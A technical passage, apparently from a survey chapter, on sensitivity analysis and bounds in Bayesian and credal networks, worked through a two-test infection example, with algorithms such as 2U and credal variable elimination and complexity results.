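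The bound follows from the joint distribution. Lowering s₂ to 0.7 multiplies the probability of every case with an infected patient and a positive second test by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. It multiplies the probability of every case with an infected patient and a negative second test by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and it doesn't change the probabilities of the uninfected cases. The odds of any query are one sum of such probabilities divided by another. At worst, one sum is multiplied by 1.5 and the other by 0.875, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5/0.875, or about 1.71. In the actual query, the probability of the infected case is multiplied by 1.5 and that of the uninfected case stays the same, so the odds grow by a factor of only 1.5.

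Some changes reach the bound exactly. If the prior probability of infection doubled to 0.20, the prior odds would be 2.25 times as high. The odds of infection after the two tests would increase by the same factor, and the answer would be 0.308.

The logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest factors is the Chan–Darwiche distance, which the previous section used to compare co-variation rules. If the distance is d, no query's odds can change by more than a factor of eᵈ. Chan and Darwiche (2012) explain in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* that changing a single table moves the whole distribution by the same distance as the table. For the test with three possible results, the proportional rule had a distance of 0.81, so it can change the odds of any query by a factor of at most 2.25. The uniform rule had a distance of 1.22, so the factor could be as high as 3.4.

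A second case comes from a fire alarm network that Chan and Darwiche use throughout their work. There is smoke in a building, but no report of people leaving. The network gives a probability of 0.25 that there is a fire, and they wanted it to be at least 0.5. One way to get there is to lower the probability of smoke when there is no fire by 0.007, from 0.01 to 0.003, which raises the probability of fire by about 0.25. For that change, the bound on the probability of fire runs from 0.09 to 0.53, so the new value is close to the upper limit.

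Such a small change can do this because it is large on the log-odds scale. Going from 0.01 to 0.003 divides the odds by more than three, whereas going from 0.40 to 0.45, a much larger step in absolute terms, multiplies the odds by only 1.23.

### Tighter bounds from a little more information

The Chan–Darwiche bound uses only the current values of the entry and the answer. Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds*, showed that its limits, plotted against the entry, are two hyperbolas, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other falling from 1 to 0, which cross at the current values. Every sensitivity function through that point lies between them.

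Knowing where the evidence is in the graph can narrow the bounds. If the evidence doesn't include the entry's variable or any of its descendants, the probability of the evidence doesn't depend on the entry, so the sensitivity function is a straight line. The function must stay between 0 and 1 as the entry goes from 0 to 1, so its slope must be between -1 and 1.

In a follow-up, *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012), the same two researchers assume that the analyst knows how the probability of the evidence depends on the entry, but not how the query does. For s₂, the probability of the evidence is 0.161 − 0.08s₂. The probability of query and evidence together is an unknown straight line that equals 0.016 at s₂ = 0.8. It cannot be negative or exceed the probability of the evidence, so the steepest rising line is zero at s₂ = 0 and the steepest falling line is zero at s₂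 = 1. If s₂ falls to 0.7, the answer must therefore lie between 0.133 and 0.229, instead of between 0.103 and 0.253. The upper limit is the exact answer because a perfect second test would rule out infection after a negative result, which means the true line is also zero at s₂ = 1.

In the paper's example, an entry x is 0.1 and the answer is 0.6. The general bound allows a slope of up to 2.67, but if the probability of the evidence is proportional to x + 2, the slope can be at most 0.95. One inward and one outward pass show how the probability of the evidence depends on each entry, and the analyst can then bound any number of queries without an extra pass for each.

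Many users only need to know which value of a variable is most likely. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore define an entry's admissible deviation as how far it can move before a different value becomes the most likely. In the two-test network, "not infected" is the most likely value after one positive and one negative result. Changing a single entry would reverse this only if f₁ fell below 0.02 or f₂ rose above 0.82, and no value of s₁ or s₂ alone would do so. The most likely diagnosis therefore stays the same under any single change within the stated ranges, even though the probability of infection can more than double.

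The general bound guarantees a minimum for this deviation. If the more likely of two values has probability 0.8, an entry of 0.1 can vary between about 0.03 and 0.31 without changing which value is more likely. This holds in any network and for any evidence that gives that value a probability of at least 0.8.

Leonelli and Smith (2025), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, propose a different kind of bound, based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They argue that this distance makes robustness bounds simpler and more transparent. Their bounds also use a measure of how strongly a variable depends on its parents. The weaker the dependence, the less an error in the parents' probabilities changes the variable's probabilities. For example, if the probability of a positive test is 0.7 higher for an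 infected patient than for an uninfected one, an error of 0.05 in the probability of infection changes the overall probability of a positive test by 0.035.

### Do imprecise numbers matter in practice?

The best-known evidence that they don't comes from the experiments mentioned earlier, in which diagnoses held up well under random noise. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) ran them on medical networks for liver and bile diseases and reported the results in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*. Replacing four levels of severity with "present" and "absent" had no significant effect either.

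A companion paper from the same year, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013), by Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, describes the noise experiment in detail. The team extracted three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 variables, from a larger one with 365. These covered two, three and four diseases respectively. The team simulated patients from the full network, so they knew which diseases each patient had. They revealed the findings in five phases, from the symptoms a patient volunteers to biopsy results.

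They then added normally distributed noise to the base-10 log-odds of the entries, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. This is a lot of noise. At the lowest level, a deviation of one standard deviation multiplies or divides an entry's odds by ten, which moves an entry of 0.8 to 0.98 or 0.29. They disturbed three kinds of entries separately:

- link probabilities, the chance that a disease produces a finding
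- leak probabilities, the chance that a finding appears without any cause in the network
- prior probabilities of the diseases

The 273 networks were the three originals plus ten noisy copies for each combination of original network, noise level and kind of entry. There were 291,200 runs in total.

The score was the probability a network gave to the true state of each disease, averaged over the test cases. With all findings revealed and no noise, it was 0.978. More noise consistently lowered the score, and noise in the links lowered it most overall. Link noise mainly reduced the probability of diseases that were present. Noise in the leaks mainly produced false alarms.

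Henrion and colleagues offer two explanations for the small losses. One is that many of the correct probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where noise has little effect. The other is the averaging, to which Kjærulff and van der Gaag objected. If a disease has probability 0.7 given certain findings, a network that always outputs 0.7 assigns the true state an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A network that outputs 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half has the same average.

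Exaggeration can even raise the score, since a network that always outputs 1 in this example would score 0.7. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy network can score higher because it differs from the original. They also warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis. So the experiments are good evidence only about average diagnostic scores in networks of this kind.

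Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that results from log-odds noise may be valid only while the distribution of noisy values has a single peak. In the companion paper's illustration, which uses an entry of 0.8, there is one peak at standard deviations up to 0.5 and two, near 0 and 1, at standard deviations of 1 or more. All three noise levels in the experiment therefore fall outside the single-peak range. Noise this large is a poor model of an expert who is slightly wrong, because it usually turns "likely" into "almost certain" or "almost impossible".

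Chan and Darwiche responded with a formula that accounts for part of the robustness and also shows where it ends. If the entry is x and the answer is p, the slope can be no steeper than

p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x))

The numerator is small when the answer is close to 0 or 1, so the answer barely moves unless the entry is also extreme. This fits the high probabilities in the medical experiments. The denominator is small when the entry is close to 0 or 1, so the slope can be steepest when the entry is extreme and the answer is near 0.5. With x = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the slope can be as steep as 25.

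They construct a case where this happens. Two independent yes-or-no variables X and Y have probabilities 0.001 and 0.999 of being "yes", and somebody observes that their values are the same. Both being "yes" is as likely as both being "no", so the probability that Y is "yes" is now 0.5. If X's original probability is 0 instead of 0.001, the same observation gives Y a probability of 0. This drop from 0.5 to 0 occurs however small X's original probability was, as long as the original probabilities of X and Y added up to 1.

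The fire-alarm network has a less artificial example. When there is a report of people leaving the building but no smoke, the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm is 0.50. Lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 raises the probability of tampering to 0.65, and few experts could say which of the two false-report probabilities is right.

This formula covers a small change to one entry, so it can't fully explain why the medical networks withstood heavy noise in many entries at once. Under the Chan–Darwiche bound, changing the odds of even a single entry by a factor of ten could lower an answer from 0.978 to 0.82. The averaging must account for some of the remaining robustness.

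The oesophagus network, with 42 variables and 932 entries, is a counterexample from medicine. Van der Gaag and Renooij analysed it with data from 156 patients and found considerable sensitivity, including a slope of 6.97 for one patient. Without any evidence, 206 entries could influence the probabilities of the cancer stages, but for some patients as many as 826 could. They conclude that sensitivity may vary between applications. That seems to fit the research as a whole, so a modeller can't rely on results from someone else's network. Entries near 0 or 1 are a good place to start checking, especially if the answer is near 0.5.

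### What single changes miss

One-way analysis assumes that an entry can change on its own. This assumption fails in the two-test network if both tests come from the same kit, because a better kit raises both s₁ and s₂. Raising s₁ makes infection more likely, while raising s₂ makes it less likely. With s₁ = s₂ = s, the probability that a patient is infected and has these results is 0.1 × s × (1 − s), which contains s². The answer rises until s = 0.5 and then falls, so the ends of a range may not give the smallest and largest values.

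Repeated entries are common in networks that model something over time, because the same table applies at every step. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) studies a network used to monitor intensive-care patients for pneumonia each day. After n days, the sensitivity function for an entry x can contain powers up to xⁿ, and it may rise over some values of x and fall over others.

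In one example, a doctor is assumed to order more tests if the probability of pneumonia is between 0.12 and 0.64, and to withhold treatment if it is lower. One patient's probability on day 4 was 0.134, so the doctor would order tests. That decision depends on a table entry of 0.7, the probability that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white blood cell count. If the true value were below 0.676, the doctor would withhold treatment instead.

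One-way analysis also assumes that all the other entries are correct. If two entries x and y from different tables are both uncertain, the sensitivity function has the form

(α₁xy + α₂x + α₃y + α₄) / (β₁xy + β₂x + β₃y + β₄)

If the two entries, x and y, come from different rows of the same table, the xy terms disappear, because each product in the joint distribution contains only one entry from that table. With either x or y fixed, the answer is an ordinary one-way function of the other, so its smallest and largest values over a rectangle of x and y values are at the corners.

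When the two most influential entries, s₂ and f₁, vary together, the probability of infection ranges from 0.062 to 0.372. When they vary separately, the highest probabilities are 0.229 and 0.283. Adding those two increases to the starting value of 0.165 gives 0.347, so the combined increase is larger than the sum of the separate increases. The combined decrease is smaller than the sum of the separate decreases, because a probability can't go below zero.

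Entries that look unimportant on their own can also matter together. In Chan and Darwiche's fire-alarm network, the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm, given smoke and people leaving, is 2.87 percent. Suppose an expert thinks it should be at most 1 percent. Changing several entries in the alarm's own table at once can lower it that far, but changing any one of them can't, so a one-way analysis would make the table look irrelevant.

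The computation grows quickly as more entries are analysed together. With n entries, the numerator and the denominator can each have 2ⁿ constants, or 1,024 for ten entries, though many may be zero. There are also many more groups to examine, since the 932 entries of the oesophagus network form 433,846 pairs but more than 134 million groups of three.

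## Exact lower and upper probabilities in credal networks

Varying entries in pairs or triples leaves the other entries fixed. The lower and upper probabilities of a query account for every uncertain row varying at once. In a separately specified network, an analyst can find both by checking only the corners of the rows' credal sets.

### Why the corners are enough

Hold every row fixed except one, and let that row move along a straight line from one permitted distribution to another. Let t be the fraction of the way it has moved. As in one-way analysis, the probability of query and evidence together and the probability of the evidence are both linear in t, so the answer has the form of a sensitivity function:

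P(query | evidence) = (a + bt) / (c + dt)

Its slope never changes sign, so one end of the line gives an answer at least as high as any point in between.

This makes it possible to move any row to a corner without lowering the answer. In the five-sided region that came from the expert's comparative judgements, for example, any line through a point inside the region meets the boundary at two places, and at one of them the answer is at least as high as at the starting point. That place is on an edge, which is also a straight line, so the row can move to one of the edge's two corners without lowering the answer. The row then stays at that corner while the next row moves in the same way. Once all the rows are at corners, the answer is at least as high as at the start. The highest answer over all combinations of corners is therefore the upper probability, and the same argument in the other direction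 gives the lower one.

In the two-test network with one positive and one negative result, the midpoints give a probability of 0.165. If we then change the parameters one at a time, keeping each change, the probability rises to 0.182 with s₁ at 0.9, 0.250 with s₂ at 0.7, 0.400 with f₁ at 0.05, and 0.414 with f₂ at 0.15.

The argument depends on separate specification because one row must be able to change without changing another, which would not be the case if both tests shared the parameter s.

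The strong extension also contains weighted averages of these networks, but they don't widen the bounds. Mauá and Cozman prove this by showing that the answer from an average lies between the answers from its parts. If P gives weight α to P′ and 1 − α to P″, then

P(query | evidence) = β × P′(query | evidence) + (1 − β) × P″(query | evidence)

where β = α P′(evidence) / (α P′(evidence) + (1 − α) P″(evidence)). For example, an equal mixture of the two-test networks with the highest and lowest answers, 0.414 and 0.052, gives 0.170. This is below the halfway point because the evidence is about twice as likely in the network with the lower answer.

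Gaps in a range don't change the bounds either. *CREPO* (2021), which presents a repository for testing credal network algorithms, notes that replacing each row's set with its convex hull doesn't change query results. If the first test came from one of two factories, so that s₁ is either 0.7 or 0.9, the bounds are the same as for the whole interval.

### The two-test network at its sixteen corners

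The table shows the probability of infection, given a positive first test and a negative second one, at all sixteen corners of the two-test network with separate rows.

| | f₁ = 0.15, f₂ = 0.05 | f₁ = 0.15, f₂ = 0.15 | f₁ = 0.05, f₂ = 0.05 | f₁ = 0.05, f₂ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ = 0.7, s₂ = 0.9 | **0.052** | 0.057 | 0.141 | 0.155 |
| s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.174 | 0.190 |
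| s₁ = 0.7, s₂ = 0.7 | 0.141 | 0.155 | 0.329 | 0.354 |
| s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 0.7 | 0.174 | 0.190 | 0.387 | **0.414** |

The lower probability is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.12825) = 0.052, and the upper probability is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.03825) = 0.414. Varying only s₂ and f₁, the two most influential entries, gave a range from 0.062 to 0.372, so the other two entries widen the range only a little.

The highest answer comes from the network in which the first test is as good as the ranges allow and the second is as bad as they allow, so the positive result is strong evidence and the negative result is weak evidence. The lowest answer comes from the opposite combination. Even in the network with the highest answer, "not infected" is more likely than "infected".

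### Evidence that might have probability zero

These calculations divide by the probability of the evidence, so that probability must be positive. In the two-test network it is never below 0.045, but a range that includes 0 or 1 can allow it to be 0.

Suppose the network also has a variable for whether the laboratory was open that day. This variable is not connected to the others, and the probability that the laboratory was open could be anything from 0 to 1. The evidence is now that the laboratory was open, the first test was positive and the second was negative. If the probability that the laboratory was open were 0, this evidence would be impossible.

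Regular conditioning, the rule from the first section, discards distributions that give the evidence probability zero. It requires only that the upper probability of the evidence be positive. Here it discards the networks in which the laboratory is never open, and the range for infection stays at 0.052 to 0.414.

Natural conditioning, from Walley's work on imprecise probability, applies Bayes' rule only if the lower probability of the evidence is positive. Otherwise, it allows every distribution for the query. The range for infection would then be 0 to 1, even though the laboratory's opening is unrelated to infection. Natural conditioning is the more cautious rule, but in a case like this it discards useful information. Mauá and Cozman use regular conditioning in their review.

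Mauá and Cozman show that if each row has finitely many corners, the answer still has a smallest and a largest value after discarding the distributions that give the evidence probability zero. This holds even though some of the remaining distributions give the evidence a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution that gives the evidence probability zero adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so mixing it with another distribution leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a laboratory that is open with probability 0.001 gives the same bounds as one that is always open. The bounds therefore still occur at corners where the evidence is possible.

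### Enumerating the combinations

The simplest exact algorithm takes each row's credal set as a list of corners, runs an ordinary Bayesian network calculation for every combination of corners, and keeps the smallest and largest answers.

The two-test network doesn't require the whole list, because the odds of infection are a product with one factor for each entry, so each entry has a best end that doesn't depend on the others. This isn't true in general. For example, if a clerk reports the result of the second test and might get it wrong more than half the time, whether a higher s₂ raises or lowers the probability of infection depends on the clerk's error rate. A search that improves one row at a time may therefore stop at a combination that no single change can improve, even though a better one exists.

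Da Rocha and Cozman describe a method by Cano, Cano and Moral that organizes the search inside an ordinary Bayesian network. The method gives each uncertain table an extra parent, and each value of that parent selects one version of the table. This works badly for tables with many rows. In da Rocha and Cozman's example with four three-valued variables, one table has 27 rows with three corners each, so its extra parent would need 3²⁷ values, or about 7.6 trillion. Moral and Cano later suggested a separate extra parent for each row, and each of these parents needs only three values in this example.

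Mauá and Cozman proved that every combination of the rows' corners is an extreme point of the strong extension, so any reduction in computation must come from the particular query and evidence. Da Rocha and Cozman had earlier thought that many combinations might not be extreme points and would therefore be redundant.

Some tables have no effect on the answer. If the patient has taken only the first test, the second test's table is irrelevant, and checking four corners is enough to show that the probability of infection after a positive result is between 0.341 and 0.667. Cozman and Mauá describe a general procedure for discarding irrelevant tables. It removes each variable unless it or one of its descendants is observed or queried, cuts the arrows that leave observed variables, and drops whatever is no longer connected to the query.

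An observed variable with no children in the remaining network allows another reduction. Da Rocha and Cozman prove that only the lowest and highest probabilities of its observed value matter in each row. In their example, two three-valued variables are the parents of a third, and each of the eleven rows has five corners, which gives 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 combinations. Once the third variable is observed, each of its nine rows needs only two numbers, which leaves 5 × 5 × 2⁹ = 12,800 combinations.

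They also combine the search with variable elimination, a standard algorithm for Bayesian networks that removes variables one at a time. To remove a variable, the algorithm multiplies all the tables that include it, sums over its values, and replaces those tables with the result. In a credal network, each step produces a set of possible tables, and any table that is a weighted average of others is redundant. Da Rocha and Cozman found that checking whole tables for redundancy rarely removed anything once the tables had about six dimensions. Their algorithm therefore keeps rows separate for as long as possible and checks each one on its own.

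In both tests, the algorithm examined only a small fraction of the candidates. In one network with loops, it examined 2,393, while full enumeration had 2²⁰ combinations to consider and ran out of memory. The other test used a network for diagnosing why a car won't start, in which da Rocha and Cozman had given two of the variables a third value. There, the algorithm examined 3,490 candidates out of more than a billion.

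### 2U: passing intervals between variables

When every variable in a polytree has two values, no search through combinations is necessary. Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998) extended Judea Pearl's standard message-passing algorithm for polytrees, in which each variable sends its neighbors a summary of the evidence on its own side of the graph. Their algorithm, *2U*, uses intervals as the summaries.

In the two-test network, each test sends the infection variable a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result if the patient is infected divided by its probability if the patient is not. For the positive first test, the ratio is s₁/f₁, which lies between 0.7/0.15 ≈ 4.67 and 0.9/0.05 = 18. For the negative second test, it is (1 − s₂)/(1 − f₂), which lies between 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105 and 0.3/0.85 ≈ 0.353.

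The prior odds of infection are 1/9. Multiplying them by the two lower ends gives odds of 0.055, and multiplying them by the two upper ends gives odds of 0.706. As probabilities, these are 0.052 and 0.414, the same bounds as before. Twenty such tests would have 2⁴⁰ combinations of corners, or about 1.1 trillion, but 2U would need only twenty intervals.

Messages can also pass through variables that nobody observes. Suppose the doctor doesn't see the second test, but a clerk reports that it was negative. The clerk misreports each kind of result with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. Let λ be the probability of this report if the test was positive, divided by its probability if the test was negative. It ranges from 0.01/0.99 to 0.05/0.95. The second test then sends the infection variable the ratio

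(λs₂ + 1 − s₂) / (λf₂ + 1 − f₂)

Since λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, it must have the same value in both. The algorithm tries each end of λ's interval with the ends of s₂ and f₂ and keeps the smallest and largest results, 0.115 and 0.393. The probability of infection now ranges from 0.056 to 0.440. The unreliable clerk makes the negative result weaker evidence, so both bounds rise.

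Each message from a parent to a child is an interval for the parent's probability, given the evidence on the parent's side. For a variable with several parents, the algorithm must try every combination of their intervals' endpoints, so each extra parent doubles the work. If the number of parents per variable is bounded, the total work grows linearly with the size of the network.

The algorithm depends on both of its restrictions. In a polytree, messages that reach a variable from different neighbors depend on different rows, so they can all be at their best endpoints at the same time. In a graph with loops, two messages can depend on the same row, which might have to be at opposite ends of its range to give each message its best endpoint.

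When a variable has two values, the evidence on one side of it affects the result only through a single ratio, and later steps need only the smallest and largest values of that ratio. When the variable has three values, a message contains two independent ratios. One choice of corners may give a higher first ratio and another a higher second ratio, and which choice is better can depend on messages that haven't arrived yet. The algorithm would have to keep both, and the number of candidates could grow at every step.

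Replacing a four-valued variable with two yes-or-no variables doesn't remove this difficulty. Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues prove in *Generalized Loopy 2U* that such a conversion can preserve the strong extension exactly if it also adds variables that select the corners. But the converted graph generally has loops, so 2U is no longer exact.

The algorithm can handle evidence of probability zero by allowing infinity as a message. For example, if f₁ could be 0, the upper bound on the first test's ratio would be infinite, and the upper probability of infection would be 1. This agrees with regular conditioning.

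For 2U, it doesn't matter whether the input is given as corners or as constraints, because an interval for a variable with two values gives both.

### Credal variable elimination

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) gives an exact algorithm for graphs of any shape and variables with any number of values. The algorithm is a form of variable elimination that keeps a list of candidates, each a pair of tables. By the end, each pair has become two numbers, where p is the probability of the evidence with the query false and q is the probability of the evidence with the query true. The answer for that candidate is q/(p + q). Both numbers come from the same choice of corners, so the numerator and denominator belong to the same network.

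For the upper probability, a smaller p and a larger q are better. One pair dominates another if its first part is nowhere larger and its second part is nowhere smaller. The algorithm deletes dominated pairs after each step. This is safe because the remaining steps only multiply by nonnegative numbers and add, so a dominated pair can never lead to a higher upper probability than the pair that dominates it. For the lower probability, the comparisons are reversed.

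In the two-test network, the positive first test gives four pairs of the form (f₁, s₁):

(0.05, 0.7), (0.05, 0.9), (0.15, 0.7), (0.15, 0.9)

The pair (0.05, 0.9) dominates the other three. Combining it with the four possibilities for the negative second test gives four new pairs, of which (0.05 × 0.85, 0.9 × 0.3) = (0.0425, 0.27) dominates the rest. Multiplying by the prior probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives (0.03825, 0.027), and normalizing gives the answer, 0.414. The algorithm evaluates eight candidates instead of sixteen.

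Usually more than one pair remains. For example, (0.02, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.03) would give answers of 0.333 and 0.375, and neither pair dominates the other. If a later sum adds 0.01 to the second number of each, the answers become 0.500 and 0.444, which reverses their order. The algorithm can't determine in advance whether this will happen, so it must keep both pairs.

Deletion can begin only after the query is included in the calculation. Until then, the two tables in each pair are identical, so no pair can dominate a different one. Mauá and colleagues therefore include the query in the first step, even if the usual order would include it later.

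The 2011 paper assumes that the evidence has positive probability under every distribution. The version in Mauá and Cozman's review also deletes all-zero pairs. These pairs come from networks where the evidence is impossible, so deleting them amounts to regular conditioning.

This algorithm suits rows whose corners are known or easy to list, such as those from the imprecise Dirichlet model. The lists may include distributions that aren't corners. However, the algorithm works with complete tables, so a table whose rows are specified separately must first be expanded into every combination of one listed distribution per row. A table with nine rows and five corners per row becomes 5⁹ = 1,953,125 tables.

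### Multilinear programming

When a credal set is given as constraints, listing its corners may be impractical, as in the earlier example with 252 corners. Multilinear programming uses the constraints directly, treating every uncertain table entry as an unknown and passing the whole problem to an optimization solver. "Multilinear" means that the formulas are linear in each unknown when the others are fixed.

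Such programs work with sums of products, so the modeller has to remove the division by the probability of the evidence. A method called the Charnes–Cooper transformation does this with an extra unknown z, which stands for 1/P(evidence). For the upper probability in the two-test network, the problem becomes:

maximize q₁, subject to

q₁ = z × 0.1 × s₁ × (1 − s₂)

q₀ = z × 0.9 × f₁ × (1 − f₂)

q₁ + q₀ = 1 and z ≥ 0

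with s₁ and s₂ between 0.7 and 0.9, and f₁ and f₂ between 0.05 and 0.15.

Here q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of "infected" and "not infected" given the evidence. They must add up to one, so z must equal 1/P(evidence). At the solution, the evidence has probability 0.06525, so z is about 15.3 and q₁ is 15.3 × 0.027 = 0.414. If the evidence had probability zero, q₁ and q₀ would both be zero for every z, so the constraint that they add up to one excludes such networks, as regular conditioning requires.

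Another way to avoid the division is to guess the answer and correct the guess. If the evidence always has positive probability, the lower probability is the number μ for which the smallest value of

P(query and evidence) − μ × P(evidence)

is exactly zero. Mauá and colleagues call this the generalized Bayes rule. In the two-test network, the smallest value is about 0.0002 for μ = 0.05 and about −0.0011 for μ = 0.06, so the lower probability lies between these two guesses. Each guess requires a multilinear program without a quotient. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) also notes that a sequence of multilinear programs can replace one with a quotient.

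The formulas can be enormous when written out in full. Cozman and Mauá give the example of a query variable with n unobserved yes-or-no children, each with an observed child. The probability of the evidence for one value of the query is a sum of 2ⁿ products, or more than a million when n = 20. Variable elimination with symbols instead of numbers splits this sum into twenty short formulas with two products each. Their results become additional unknowns in the program. The number of unknowns then depends mainly on the network's treewidth.

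The problem is much easier if every variable except the query is observed. To minimize the probability of one value of the query, the analyst sets the probabilities of the observations to their lower bounds given that value and to their upper bounds given every other value. This leaves an ordinary linear program. The two-test network is such a case, which is why its best corners were easy to find.

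For harder problems, solvers usually use branch and bound. They divide the ranges of the unknowns into smaller regions and replace the products in each region with simpler constraints that every original solution still satisfies. When the goal is an upper probability, solving this simplified problem gives an upper bound on the probability for every network in the region. The solver discards the region if a network it has already found gives a probability above that bound, and otherwise divides the region further. It stops when the highest probability found equals the highest bound among the remaining regions.

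Good initial bounds make this faster. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) gets them from a quick method that gives a range guaranteed to contain the true one, and from a local search that finds actual networks with extreme answers. Branch and bound then closes the gap between the two sets of bounds.

Multilinear programming is the natural choice when rows are given by linear constraints. It can also handle constraints that link several rows, such as the earlier inequality about two causes acting together, because each can be added directly to the program. But Cozman and Mauá warn that few solvers exist, that numerical problems are frequent, and that the method works for at most a few dozen variables.

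If the corners are known, the modeller can turn the problem into an integer program, which has much better solvers. An unknown b that must be 0 or 1 selects the corner. For example, s₂ becomes 0.7 + 0.2b. The modeller can then replace the product of b and another unknown r between 0 and 1 with a new unknown t that satisfies four linear constraints: t ≥ 0, t ≤ b, t ≤ r and t ≥ r + b − 1.

Mauá and colleagues compared integer programming with their elimination algorithm on random networks of 10 to 30 variables. They observed all the variables without children, asked about a variable without parents, and limited each method to 12 hours and 2 gigabytes of memory. The table gives some of their results, with median times for the solved cases.

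| Network | Values per variable | Candidate tables per variable | Credal variable elimination | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, with loops | 2 | 4 | 100% solved, 4 seconds | 73% solved, 3.2 hours |
| 20 variables, with loops | 2 | 2 | 95% solved, 2 minutes | 46% solved, 2.2 hours |
| 30 variables, with loops | 2 | 2 | 26% solved, 2.4 hours | 3% solved, 2.6 hours |
| 20 variables, polytree | 4 | 2 | 100% solved, 39 seconds | none solved |
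| 20 variables, polytree | 4 | 4 | 6% solved, 5.7 hours | 36% solved, 1.5 hours |

Elimination did better than integer programming in most groups, but not in the last one, where the lists of candidates grew too long. Mauá and colleagues suspect that numerical problems worsened integer programming's results, so the comparison may partly reflect the solver they used. Among networks with loops and only two candidate tables per variable, elimination solved 95 percent of those with 20 variables and 26 percent of those with 30.

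## What makes exact bounds costly, and how to approximate them

Exact algorithms for general graphs already have difficulty with 30 variables. Better software can raise this limit, but results from complexity theory suggest that no algorithm can remove it. They also identify the networks whose exact bounds are easy to compute. For other networks, a modeller has to accept approximate bounds, which differ in what they guarantee.

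### Choosing and counting

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. For a credal network, the question is whether the upper probability of the query is at least some number q. Four classes matter here:

- P: an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
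- NP: if the answer is yes, there is a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, although finding it may take much longer. An example is whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums.
- PP: the question is whether at least half of all cases have some property. Each case is easy to check, but there may be exponentially many.
- NP with a PP oracle, or NP^PP: as in NP, but the algorithm that checks the solution can also get the answer to any PP question in a single step.

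A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, and the hardness results below rule out fast algorithms only if they do.

Inference in an ordinary Bayesian network, posed as deciding whether a query's probability is at least q, is PP-complete. Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning*, explain why it belongs to PP. A randomized algorithm draws a value for each variable from its table, parents first. If the query is true for the drawn values, the algorithm outputs "yes" with probability slightly above one half, and otherwise with probability slightly below one half. These two probabilities can be chosen so that the algorithm outputs "yes" more than half the time overall exactly when the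 query's probability is at least q.

A credal network also requires choosing one corner for every row, and checking each set of choices takes an ordinary inference. De Campos and Cozman proved in 2005 that this problem is complete for NP^PP. It combines the difficulty of choosing the corners with that of adding up the cases. Treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from a tree, controls only the difficulty of adding up. If the treewidth is bounded, ordinary inference takes polynomial time, but the right corners still have to be found.

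In *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (2014), Mauá, de Campos and colleagues settled several open cases and compared the strong extension with the epistemic one. In the table, a polytree is a network with no loops, even ignoring the directions of its arrows, and a tree is a polytree in which each variable has at most one parent. A hidden Markov model is a chain of unobserved states, each with its own observable reading.

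| Network | Ordinary | Strong extension | Epistemic extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shape | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |
| Bounded treewidth | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Polytree, up to three values per variable | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Polytree, two values per variable | polynomial | polynomial | open in 2014 |
| Tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
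| Tree, no evidence | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, any query | polynomial | open in 2014 | polynomial |
| Hidden Markov model, last state | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Naive Bayes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

Mauá and colleagues list the three NP-complete entries as NP-hard. They are also in NP because ordinary inference on these graphs can check a choice of corners in polynomial time.

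One three-valued variable is enough to make exact bounds hard to compute in a tree, even if that variable's own table is exact and every other variable has two values. If all the variables had two values, the 2U algorithm would compute the bounds quickly. With the three-valued variable, the problem remains hard even when every table entry is positive.

Kwisthout and van der Gaag found a matching pattern for parameter tuning, which asks whether some values of the chosen entries bring the answer to at least q. Tuning is NP^PP-complete in general, even if there is no evidence and the modeller may change only the prior probabilities of yes-or-no variables. On polytrees it is NP-complete. If the entries come from a bounded number of tables and their variables have a bounded number of parents, it is PP-complete, because there are few combinations to try and only ordinary inference remains hard.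 Kwisthout and van der Gaag conclude that tuning is tractable only if inference is easy and the number of parameters is small. One-way and two-way sensitivity analysis meet the second condition because they vary only one or two parameters.

### A hardness proof

Mauá and colleagues prove the result for three-valued polytrees by building a credal network that solves the number-splitting problem. Suppose the numbers are z₁, …, zₖ, and z is half their total. The network describes a token that starts in one of three states, each with probability 1/3, and can never leave state 3. Each number has a yes-or-no switch whose probability of "yes" may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. At step i, the token can move to state 3 only if it is in state 1 and the switch is "yes", or in state 2 and the switch is "no". In either case, it avoids state 3 with probability 2^(−zᵢ/z).

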